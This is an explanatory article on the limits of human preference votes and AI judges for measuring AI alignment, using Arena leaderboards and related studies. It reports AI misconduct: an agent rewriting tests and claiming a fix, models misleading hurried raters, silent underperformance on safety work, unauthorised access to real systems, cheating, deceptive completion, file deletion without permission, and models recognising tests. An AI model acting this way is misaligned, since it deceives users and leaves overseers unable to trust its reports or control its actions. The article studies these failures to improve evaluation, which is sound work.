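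Singh and colleagues also found large differences in how often models appeared in Arena contests. On their busiest days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in as many as 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for the company Reka. A model with ten times as many votes has a confidence interval about a third as wide. Its developer may also receive more of the users' questions to train on. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on increasing amounts of Arena data, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the gain might not carry over to its leaderboard.

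After the criticism, Arena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions of a model in parallel, it would label the score provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. Under the April 2026 policy, the score of any model tested anonymously before release is preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes", though the policy doesn't say how many. Companies may still test several versions privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to allow perhaps three private versions at a time.

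### Llama 4 on Arena

The choice of which version of a model to test can affect its ranking more than luck does, as happened with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. The version that did well on Arena, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the one Meta released for download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a "customized model to optimize for human preference".

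LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests to show what voters had liked. The model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', and often contained emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then added the released version, which ranked 32nd, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

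The 27 private versions may have helped Meta find a style that voters liked, but the public evidence doesn't show how it chose the experimental version. Luck can't explain a fall of this size. Voters preferred that version's answers, and more votes would have confirmed this. The score was misleading because people could reasonably assume it belonged to the model they could download.

Under Arena's current policy, a company that wants a score for a model before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the public one. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it has tested the public version.

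## Why human preference is a weak measure of alignment

An Elo rating from human raters measures which outputs people choose after a short look. This is somewhat relevant to alignment because people usually prefer an answer that does what they asked. But alignment also requires a model to be honest about its work, to act as its developers and users intend, and to keep doing so when nobody is checking. A rater who compares two answers sees little of this.

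Suppose a user asks two AI agents to repair a program that fails one of its tests. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a command line.) The first agent fixes the fault. The second rewrites the test so that the faulty program passes, then reports that it has fixed the fault. Both programs now pass every test, and if the second agent wrote the clearer summary, the user will probably vote for it. In November 2026, OpenAI reported a real case in which one of its models had done poor work on some safety research tasks without saying so.

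Votes also reflect only the voter's preferences. Someone who wants a convincing scam email will vote for the model that writes it, and the people who receive the email have no vote. Developers intend their models to refuse such requests, so the better-aligned model, which refuses, loses the vote.

A rater who compares two recipes for lentil soup learns nothing about most of the behaviours that make up alignment. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) divides alignment into 37 behaviours in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting correction from people) and scheming (pursuing hidden aims). It tests 24 models on 904 scenarios.

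### Errors that raters can't catch

Raters can't reward accuracy they can't check. Suppose they approve every correct answer and 40% of the wrong ones. A model that is right half the time then gets 70% approval. Training it to win approval can raise that figure by making more of its answers correct or by making its wrong answers more convincing. If raters come to approve 65% of the wrong answers, approval rises to 82.5%, the same gain as raising accuracy from 50% to about 71%. The developer can't tell from the approval rate which of the two happened.

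Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs people would rate highly. The team used two tasks with known answers, so they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a coding problem. The team trained the question-answering model once with a reward that imitated people's judgements on this task and once with a reward learned from Chatbot Arena votes. In a pilot study, people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem.

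People then judged outputs on 250 questions per task, from before and after the training, without knowing which version had produced them. The 35 readers, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per question. The ten programmers, all students of computer science or electronic engineering, had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

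| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

Approval rose in every case, but the models hardly became more accurate. With the task-specific reward, the readers were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. They reported that the trained model invented evidence or quoted the passage selectively. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed people's simple tests without fully solving the problem.

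The readers had only three minutes per question. A passage of 5,000 tokens has about 3,750 words, so someone who reads 240 words a minute gets through a fifth of it in that time. The readers would surely have caught more of the false arguments with an hour per question, but most people probably spend much less than three minutes on a vote.

Wen and colleagues concluded that ordinary training can teach a model to mislead people even when nobody intends it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They reviewed the code and found what they call major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and its reward unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans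 via RLHF* reports that Wen defended the setup as realistic and cited two papers, but the commenter was not persuaded.

The criticism casts doubt on whether standard training would have produced the same misleading models, but people did approve most of the wrong answers that the trained question-answering models gave them. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human feedback generally gives a model an incentive to mislead. The withdrawn GPT-4o update, which flattered its users, is an example from a real product. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that hurried raters miss persuasive errors, but weak evidence about how often ordinary training produces such errors.

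Both models in the experiment had about 7 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards. Newer models make fewer mistakes on tasks of this size, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, and people now give them much longer tasks.

### A day's work takes hours to check

In 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Arena (2026) reports that agents on its site wrote 40.3 million lines of code in one week, or roughly 1,000 lines per coding session. If a careful reviewer reads 200 to 400 lines an hour, reviewing one session takes 2.5 to 5 hours, and comparing two sessions takes 5 to 10 hours.

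Expert time is expensive. According to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, an analysis of Arena's business, the company Mercor charges AI labs $60 to $200 an hour for people with doctorates, doctors and lawyers to grade model outputs. If programmers cost about the same, the estimates are:

| | Fast, cheap reviewer | Slow, expensive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Time to review one session | 2.5 hours | 5 hours |
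| Cost of one session | $150 | $1,000 |
| Cost of one pairwise comparison | $300 | $2,000 |
| Cost of 780 comparisons | $234,000 | $1.56 million |

The last row uses the 780 comparisons needed to detect a 35-point Elo gap.

Expert review can also cost more than the work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) on 22 November, and its median task took an hour and cost $33. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked second, with medians of 26 minutes and $8.60. A session can include several tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, a customer who pays $8.60 for a piece of work is unlikely to pay an expert $150 to check it.

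These estimates cover only the finished code. To find out whether an agent did something it shouldn't have along the way, the reviewer also has to read the record of the session. About 32% of recent Arena sessions ended with at least 128,000 tokens in the model's context. If that were ordinary English, it would be about 96,000 words, or nearly seven hours of reading. A reviewer can skip some of it as routine output, but the deletion of a file may appear as one line in the middle.

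Reviewers who read only part of the work save time and miss errors in proportion to how much they skip. A reviewer who reads a randomly chosen tenth of the code has a one in ten chance of seeing any particular bad line.

Some work is far easier to check than to do. A proof checker can verify a long mathematical proof, and a good set of tests can find most faults in a program without anyone reading the code. But there the computer provides the evidence, and a rater's vote adds little. The tests also have to be out of the agent's reach, or it may do what the second agent did in the earlier example. AI judges can do some of the reading, but somebody still has to check their verdicts.

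Most people who use an agent do none of this. They look at the result, perhaps try it once, and then approve or complain. Their approval counts in the ranking even if the program breaks a month later.

### Failures too rare for votes to detect

A model can behave well thousands of times and then delete a customer's database. Suppose it fails seriously at a rate p, and a rater checks n of its outputs. If the failures are independent, the chance of seeing none is

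(1 − p)^n

This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So after n judgements without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table assumes five minutes for each judgement and Mercor's rates:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean judgements needed | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
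| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 | $1,500 to $5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 | $15,000 to $50,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 | $150,000 to $500,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 250,000 | $15 million to $50 million |

Ruling out a serious failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes one person 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Arena's users gave its agents 160,480 tasks in one week, so that rate would mean about 16 serious failures a week on that site alone.

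An Elo rating is even less sensitive to rare failures. Suppose a model would normally win half its contests but loses whenever it fails. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 lowers its win rate from 50% to 49.995%, a drop of 0.03 Elo points. Detecting a difference that small would take about 780 million direct votes, more than nine times as many as Arena had collected by June 2026. The rating also doesn't reflect how serious a failure is, because a loss caused by a deleted database counts the same as one caused by a clumsy sentence.

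The rule of three also assumes that raters notice every failure. If they notice only 35%, as the readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment did with wrong answers after the task-specific training, the number of judgements needed rises from 30,000 to about 86,000. With a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, 30,000 outputs contain about three failures, but a rater who wrongly flags 1% of the good outputs adds about 300 false alarms. Someone then has to check all the flagged outputs to find the real failures.

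Anthropic's search for one kind of serious failure shows how much work it can take to check transcripts. In 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have obtained internet access. It found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems, or about one in 47,000 transcripts. A person spending five minutes on each transcript would have needed about 11,750 hours to read them all. Anthropic used AI agents for the search, and they missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic came across this set later, while collecting material for the evaluation group METR, and found a fourth incident in it.

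A clean record is also weak evidence of how a model will behave in situations that the tests didn't include, and a model may be able to tell a test from real work. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, looked for attempts to sabotage safety research in Anthropic models from late 2025 and found none. It also found that models, when prompted, could reliably distinguish its alignment tests from ordinary use. The results therefore can't rule out that the models behaved well because they had recognised the tests, though they don't show that this happened.

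A model's ability to recognise tests could greatly weaken the statistical evidence. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of them. Of 30,000 judgements that found no failure, only 300 are evidence about how it acts when it believes the situation is real. The upper bound on its failure rate in real use rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Nobody knows the right percentage for a given model, so nobody can simply correct for it.

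Organisers can find failures much faster if they look where failures are likely. On 3 December 2026 Arena published a ranking of how 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) respond to dangerous requests. According to the Chinese news report *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网, 2026), Arena picked 735 requests from 180,000 real conversations. The requests involved cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, and a model should refuse all of them. Each model received each request five times in a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access, and other AI models judged whether it had helped. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs.

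The 735 requests are about one in every 245 conversations. If the sample contained no other such requests, a model with 1,000 ordinary votes would have faced only about four, too few to measure anything. In Arena's test, the same model faced all 735, for a total of 3,675 runs.

Those runs were not independent, however. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, the most compliant model, helped in 44.2% of runs. Over five tries per request, it helped at least once with 68.3% of requests. If every run had carried the same independent 44.2% risk, that figure would have been 95%, so its failures must cluster on particular requests. As with votes, an organiser therefore learns more from new requests than from repeats.

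### First place can still be unsafe

Because Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings are relative, a model can lead a ranking either because it is safe or because its rivals are worse.

In Arena's test of dangerous requests, the safest of the 15 models was Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines. It complied in 3.6% of runs, or about 130 of 3,675. Kimi K3.1 Pro was second safest, complying in 8.4%. A company can judge how much risk remains from these failure rates, but not from the ranking alone.

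To see how much an Elo rating would hide, suppose raters compare two models' responses to the same dangerous request. They pick the model that refused, and call a tie if both refused or both complied. The safer model's score is then 50% plus half the difference between the two compliance rates, which gives these gaps:

| Compliance rate of the safer model | Compliance rate of the other model | Elo gap |
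|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 44.2% | 150 |
| 50.0% | 90.6% | 150 |
| 3.6% | 8.4% | 17 |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.3 |

The first two rows have the same gap, even though one of the winning models complies with half of all dangerous requests. In the last row, one model is a hundred times safer than the other but gains only a third of a point. These results assume ideal raters, who see every failure and care about nothing else.

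CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, shows a similar pattern. It measures how often a model takes forbidden shortcuts, such as using a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a cheating probability of 11%. The next best model, Muse Spark 1.3, was at 39%, and the Gemini and DeepSeek models were at 75%. Opus 5.5 won easily, but few employers would accept an 11% cheating rate from an accountant. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the test, says that plain instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating.

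Whether a model is safe enough depends not only on its failure rate but also on how much harm each failure does and how often people use the model. An 11% chance of a shortcut may be acceptable for a first draft that somebody will check, but not for an agent with access to a bank account. Arena's "both are bad" votes give some information about absolute quality, but they record only that the voter found both answers poor. If the request was dangerous, that may just mean both models refused.

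### The case for measuring real use

Arena's leaders argue that alignment should be measured by how AI affects real users. In its October 2026 funding announcement, quoted in IT之家's *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元*, the company says that fixed tests stop working once a model detects that it is being tested. It wants a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in actual use and behaves as people expect, and offers itself for the role. It has also said that real use provides signals that no fixed test can capture on its own.

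Using users' preferences to measure alignment has several advantages. Alignment concerns what people intend, and the person who gave the task usually knows that better than a researcher who reads the record later. It is also harder for a model to mistake a real task for a test, because the user isn't testing it. And a platform with millions of users will encounter problems that no test designer thought of.

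The argument supports observing real use more than it supports voting, and Arena has itself moved away from votes for agents. On the agent leaderboard it launched in June 2026, a user works with one agent at a time, and Arena collects evidence from the session. The first version used five signals:

- whether the user finally approves or disapproves of the result;
- whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaints;
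- whether the agent successfully carries out the user's corrections;
- how quickly the agent recovers from a failed command;
- whether it tries to use a tool that doesn't exist.

The last two don't depend on the user's opinion. Arena assigns the model in each session at random, as a drug trial assigns treatments, and estimates each model's effect as

average outcome with this model − average outcome with a model drawn evenly from the whole list

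If sessions with one model succeed 72% of the time and the average across models is 65%, that model's effect is +7 percentage points. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair because no model systematically gets easier tasks. Arena computes this effect for each signal separately and then averages the results. The score is still relative to the other models, though the outcomes behind it are absolute.

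These signals mostly measure whether the agent is useful. On 8 October 2026 Arena added the Alignment Index, which it says measures how well models act in line with human intent. The index covers 27 models and 90,000 real agent sessions. Arena checks the sessions for particular kinds of misconduct rather than asking people which of two answers they prefer. According to IT之家, these are unrequested actions, statements or facts attributed to the wrong source, and false claims to have finished a task, which Arena calls deceptive completion.

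For measuring alignment, this is clearly better than a vote. If an agent deletes a file and the user doesn't notice, the deletion is still in the record. Arena found that even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they hadn't, though newer generations did better. Its earlier work on agents had described a related behavior called "bluffing", in which an agent leaves part of a task undone and presents the result as complete. Bluffing was rarer than openly incomplete work, but it can win approval because the work looks finished.

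The rankings differ too. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 had some of the highest alignment scores. In the preliminary list that IT之家 describes, Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth. By contrast, Claude models took the top three places on the Coding Index in November, although that list included newer versions.

The index doesn't solve all of these problems. If the 90,000 sessions were spread evenly, each model would have about 3,300. By the rule of three, even a model with no failures in those sessions could still have a failure rate of up to about 1 in 1,100. Checking every session for misconduct would take people 7,500 hours at five minutes each, so Arena presumably relies on AI models for most of this work, and any failures they miss will make the scores too high. Sessions on Arena's own site also can't show how an agent would behave if it controlled, for example, a company's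 payroll.

Different measures of alignment can also disagree. Grok 4.7 scored near the top of Arena's index, but Grok had a 78% probability of cheating on CheatBench, the worst figure IT Brew reports. IT Brew doesn't specify which version of Grok was tested, so part of the difference may come from comparing different models. The measures also differ in what they cover, since CheatBench tests for shortcuts in tasks designed to reveal them, while many Arena users probably ask for things that offer little opportunity to cheat.

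On the other hand, *Pressure Reveals Character* found that a single general factor explained much of the variation in the behaviour of the 24 models it tested. A model that did well on one kind of alignment test tended to do well on others. If that holds more widely, evaluators could learn quite a lot about a model from a few well-chosen measures. The Grok results are a reason to check this before relying on any single measure.

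Arena's claim to be neutral also needs some qualification, because it has sold evaluations to AI companies since September 2025 and so earns money from firms whose models it ranks. That doesn't make the index wrong, but outsiders could more easily trust it if they could inspect a sample of the sessions and how Arena judged them.

Arena has also begun to correct its preference rankings directly. In July 2026 it launched a leaderboard that ranks models by factual accuracy as well as by votes. Its December test used staged requests in a sandbox with no real users, so Arena could try hundreds of dangerous requests without putting anyone at risk. In 29.5% of cases, the model refused only after it had started to act, which voters who saw only the final reply would have missed.

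## Extending human judgement with AI judges

An AI judge can compare two answers for a small fraction of a cent, while paying a person to do it costs 20 cents or more. This price difference is a reason to use AI judges for most comparisons. Whether this works depends on how closely their choices match people's, and on whether people's choices are the right standard.

### Replacing the raters

The simplest approach is to leave people out. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, took 2,000 comparisons that Arena's visitors had already voted on, covering 20 strong models, and had Google's open model Gemma 4 31B judge them again. The judge marked each answer from 0 to 10, and a formula turned the two marks into a probability:

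P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3(mark of A − mark of B)))

A lead of three marks therefore counts as 71% of a win. The team fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to these probabilities, and they differed from the ratings based on human votes by 54 points on average. At the prices the team reports, 2,000 AI judgements cost about 50 cents, while the same number from people, at 20 cents each, would cost $400.

A 54-point error does little harm when models are far apart and a great deal when they are close. Suppose the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The error in the gap between two models then has a standard deviation of about 96 points:

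| True lead | Chance that the AI judge ranks the wrong model higher |
|---|---|
| 7 points | 47% |
| 34 points | 36% |
| 100 points | 15% |
| 200 points | 2% |

The first two rows show the top model's lead over the second and fifteenth models on Arena's November 2026 text leaderboard. A judge like this one would put the top two in the right order barely more often than a coin toss would, but it could still show a developer whether a new model belongs near the top or the bottom. Part of the error is luck, because the average model appeared in at most about 200 of the comparisons.

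The choice of AI judge can also change a model's ranking. Kargi and Salinas (2026) give an example from Arena-Hard in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*. Gemini 2.5 won 79% of its comparisons with one judge and 49% with another, which moved it from second place to eighth. The published margins of error were about 2 percentage points because they accounted for chance but not for the choice of judge.

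### Why agreement on close pairs says little

People often check an AI judge by counting how often it agrees with individual votes. Agreement looks poor, but much of the disagreement probably comes from the votes themselves. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of 39,716 Arena votes that had picked a winner. In *JudgeArena*, general-purpose judges had a Cohen's kappa of 0.11 to 0.17 with the voters. When the JudgeArena team re-rated 200 comparisons by hand, its own kappa with them was only 0.20.

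Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explain that such figures can mislead because an overall agreement rate counts evenly split and lopsided pairs equally. If voters split evenly over a pair, every judge agrees with half of them. If they split 90 to 10, a judge agrees with either 90% or 10% of them, depending on which answer it picks. In a Bradley-Terry fit, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by the gap between the two strengths (in natural-log units), so reversing a verdict between equals leaves it unchanged.

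They first tested this with simulated judges that all agreed with exactly 60% of the human choices. Some spread their errors evenly across all pairs, while others made more errors on pairs that were far apart. The more errors a judge made on those pairs, the worse the ranking it produced.

Six AI judges then ranked 200 school texts by how easy they were to understand, and 200 student essays by quality. On the school texts, the small model Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict on 78% of pairs when the two texts swapped places, while GPT-5.4 nano did so on only 22%. Yet their rankings matched the teachers' about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Across both collections, the accuracy of a judge's ranking correlated strongly with its consistency on distant pairs (0.90) but only weakly with its consistency on close pairs (0.25). With just 12 data points, the second figure is very uncertain.

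How much close pairs matter depends on what the judge is for. School essays vary a lot in quality, so a judge that handles the easy pairs well can sort most of them. The leading AI models are close together in quality, as Brocai and Becker acknowledge, so a judge that ranks them must handle close pairs well too. To test whether it does, an organiser needs many votes on each close pair, because a single vote is nearly a coin toss.

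### A judge trained on past votes

A general-purpose AI judge has to guess what Arena's voters like. A model trained on millions of their votes can learn it. Arena took this approach in AutoEval, which it introduced in July 2026 to rank a new model within an hour of its release. A reward model, meaning a model that predicts how much people will like an answer, gives each answer a single score. AutoEval then works in four steps:

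1. It samples real questions and answers from recent Arena contests.
2. The new model answers the same questions.
3. The reward model scores the new answer and the old one, and converts the difference into a probability that a voter would prefer the new one.
4. The usual ranking calculation combines these probabilities with the human votes on all the other models.

Arena labels the resulting score "AutoEval" until enough people have voted. It reports that its reward model predicts human preferences on text 8% to 10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

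To test the system, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rank models released later. The rank correlation with the human leaderboard was above 0.98. This sounds nearly perfect, but a correlation across all the models can hide mistakes among the leaders. The usual formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n³ − n)

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. With 40 models, suppose AutoEval put the top eight in exactly the reverse order and the other 32 in the right places. Then Σd² is 168 and ρ is still 0.984. The correlation is high because it is easy to tell the top of a long list from the bottom.

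Arena's figures for pairs of models are more informative. Among more than 40 test models, AutoEval picked the better of two over 90% of the time when their scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. If this holds for future models, AutoEval is at least as precise as the first 1,000 human votes, which leave an uncertainty of about 20 points in either direction. It should reliably put November's leader ahead of the fifteenth model. The leader's seven-point lead over second place is harder to detect. Arena gives no accuracy figure for gaps of that size, though it notes that human votes can't separate models within 5 points of each other either.

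Arena tested its own product on a few months of new models. It is still working on several problems, including that users' expectations change and that the differences between models become subtler. AutoEval therefore needs a steady supply of new human votes, and it may be least reliable when a new model differs most from earlier ones.

### How far off could the rating be?

An organiser without millions of votes can still measure how wrong an AI judge tends to be and allow for it. Kargi and Salinas did this with eight open-weight judges, each assessing about 25,000 Arena comparisons covering 55 models.

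They first found that the judges ordered the models well but exaggerated the distances between them. Suppose people prefer model A's answers to B's 60% of the time, a lead of 70 Elo points. An AI judge that detects A's slight advantage more consistently might choose A 80% of the time, which makes the lead 241 points. Treating each verdict as a full win ignores how narrow many of the wins were.

The remedy is to count each verdict as a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−βs)), where s is the difference between the judge's marks and β sets how much each mark counts. With β = 0.5, a lead of one mark counts as a 62% win and a lead of six marks as a 95% win. Kargi and Salinas chose β to match human votes on the other models, so they needed no votes on the model they were rating. The average error fell from 46 points to 18, and the order of the models barely changed. On the newer collection of votes that *JudgeArena*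 also used, the errors were between 17 and 31 points, compared with 54 in *JudgeArena*. *JudgeArena* used far fewer comparisons and a fixed β, which probably explains much of the difference.

The size of the judge's lead may matter less than this suggests. When the team counted every AI verdict as a 75% win, the average error was 17.5 points, slightly lower than with the marks. They picked 75% after seeing which value worked best, so the comparison favours the simpler method. Still, most of the improvement seems to come from shrinking an exaggerated scale.

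Even a corrected rating is an estimate, so they added a margin of error with a method called conformal prediction:

1. Take a group of models that have both a human rating and an AI-based one.
2. For each model, divide the difference between the two ratings by the standard error of the AI-based one.
3. Sort the results from smallest to largest and choose a cut-off, q, near the top. With 27 models and a target of 90%, q is the 26th value.
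4. Give a new model the interval from its AI-based rating minus q standard errors to its rating plus q standard errors.

If the new model is like a random draw from the same group, its value is equally likely to fall in any of the 28 positions among the others. The chance that it falls at or below the 26th is 26/28, or 93%. This guarantee holds even if the judge is bad, but the intervals will then be wide.

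In the tests, the intervals contained the human rating 92% to 96% of the time. Their typical half-width ranged from 37 points for the best judge to 72 for the worst. The top 15 models on Arena's November leaderboard are within 34 points of one another, so intervals this wide could not separate them.

The assumption that new models resemble old ones can also fail. When Kargi and Salinas calculated q from one set of Arena votes and applied it to a newer set, their 90% intervals contained the human rating only 71% of the time. Recalculating q with human ratings of some newer models raised this to 94%. The guarantee holds only on average across models. The corrected ratings were on average 24 points too low for the strongest quarter of models and 12 points too high for the weakest, so the largest errors were near the top, where people care most about the order.

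### Correcting many AI judgements with a few human ones

An organiser who can collect some human votes on every model, including the new one, can correct the AI judge's error more directly. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) measures that error on a small set of comparisons assessed by both people and the judge, then subtracts it from the judge's results on a much larger set that only the judge has assessed.

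Suppose the AI judge prefers model A in 62% of 10,000 comparisons with other models. In another 500 comparisons, rated by both the judge and people, the judge prefers A 61% of the time and people prefer A 55% of the time. The judge overrates A by about 6 percentage points, so the corrected win rate is 62% − 6% = 56%.

The method then turns the win rates into a range of possible ranks for each model, much like Arena's rank spreads. It calculates a joint region of uncertainty for all the models' win rates and treats one model as better than another only if the region rules out a tie. With enough data, the ranges all contain the models' true human ranks simultaneously with a probability the organiser chooses, say 95%.

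Chatzi and colleagues don't need to assume how well the AI judge agrees with people, because they use human votes to estimate its errors. They do need those votes to cover a random sample of the same kinds of questions and pairs that the AI judges. In their tests on 12 models, ranges based on AI judgements alone often conflicted with the human ranking, and ranges corrected with human votes were more likely to contain it.

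The correction is safe, but a mediocre judge saves little work. The 500 differences between human and AI verdicts vary too, and if the judge agrees with people only 75% of the time, they vary about as much as the human votes do. Simply subtracting the error then gains nothing. The method avoids this by giving the AI verdicts less weight when they are less informative. For two evenly matched models, with no ties and unlimited AI judgements, the best possible gain is

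effective votes = human votes / (1 − (2a − 1)²)

where a is the share of votes on which the judge and the voter agree:

| Agreement with voters | What 500 human votes are worth |
|---|---|
| 68% | 570 |
| 75% | 670 |
| 81% | 810 |
| 90% | 1,390 |
| 95% | 2,630 |

At 68% agreement, GPT-5.2 would add only about 15% to the value of the human votes. Voters agree with one another only about 81% of the time when both pick a winner, so the lower rows are hard for any judge to reach on ordinary Arena questions.

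In November 2026, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues) extended the idea to sites that use earlier votes to choose which pairs to show. These sites show some pairs much more often than others, which can distort the ranking if one score per model doesn't describe people's preferences exactly. The paper's method, PP-Rank, gives more weight to votes on rarely shown pairs, as Arena's ranking does, and sets a separate weight for the AI verdicts on each pair.

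They proved that in large samples the AI verdicts never make the estimates less precise, and in their simulations the method cut evaluation costs by up to 53%. They also proved that unless the judge is perfect, the site has to keep showing people some pairs at random, however many AI judgements it has.

Rankings need to be more precise. In October 2026, the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could have ranked anywhere from first to 29th, according to Sargent and colleagues.

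### Several judges instead of one

Different AI judges make different mistakes, so combining several should cancel some of them. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines eight small open-weight models and gives each a weight based on how sharply it separates the outputs, as *am-ELO* does with human raters. It estimates the weights and the ranking together from the judges' probabilities, without human votes.

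On a set of news summaries, the correlation with human scores was 0.45 when the team averaged the judges' probabilities, 0.49 with an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit and 0.505 with the judges' estimated weights. That is a modest gain, and the best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, scored 0.504 alone. But an organiser without human scores wouldn't know which judge was best. The estimated weights were a fairly good guide, with a correlation of 0.72 between a judge's weight and its accuracy.

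How an organiser combines verdicts can matter more than the number of judges. When Kargi and Salinas combined their eight judges into a panel, averaging the corrected probabilities gave an average error of 16 points, compared with 18.5 for a typical single judge. Taking the most common verdict on each comparison gave an error of 56 points, because it exaggerated the distances even more.

Neither approach removes errors that the judges share. If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.5, eight judges provide less information than two independent ones. Human raters have the same problem. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that it's impossible to distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority using verdicts alone.

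### Helping people judge

AI can also help people vote better instead of voting in their place. One method is debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Debate is meant to help raters recognise flaws they would miss alone, because the opposing model can point them out.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The questions were about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 60% of the time when they saw no arguments and 88% of the time after a debate. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. Some of this gain comes from learning what is in the story, since the debaters could quote it. The result is still encouraging compared with Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which a single model argued for its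 answer and readers often believed it when it was wrong.

Later work found that debate can help when people already have strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI models than after a discussion with a single AI adviser. The benefit was smaller for people who started out sceptical of mainstream views, so debate weakened their prior beliefs without removing them.

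A simpler form of help is a written critique. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to point out errors in code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic did alone.

The danger is that people stop checking for themselves. Suppose a reviewer finds half of the faults in a program and an AI critic finds 60%. If they miss faults independently of each other, together they find 80%. If the reviewer looks only where the critic points, together they find at most 60%, and the reviewer adds nothing except perhaps a check for false alarms. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) observed this over-reliance in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking. People trusted the AI too much when they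 saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only the search results and evidence worked better. Organisers who give raters AI help should therefore test whether the raters still catch errors that the AI misses.

### When human votes are the wrong standard

Most of these methods treat human votes as the right answer, so the better they work, the more closely they reproduce the voters' mistakes. If voters give a longer answer an extra 41 points, an AI judge that imitates them perfectly will too. Correcting an AI judge with a human sample removes only the errors that the voters don't share. AI judges can also have their own bias toward longer answers. When the judges in Kargi and Salinas's study gave two answers nearly equal marks, they picked the longer one between 55% and 81% of the time.

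The objection is more serious for work that people can't check. Nobody can validate an AI judge of 1,000-line programs against voters who looked at the result for a minute. The judge might be much more accurate than the voters, but its disagreements with them would look like errors.

The prediction-powered correction works just as well with a better standard, such as verdicts from experts who spent hours on each comparison. With experts alone, confirming a 35-point gap takes about 780 comparisons, which could cost between $234,000 and $1.56 million for long coding sessions. If an AI judge agreed with the experts 90% of the time, about 280 expert comparisons would be enough, at a cost of $84,000 to $560,000 plus the cost of running the AI. This approach works only while some experts can find the faults.

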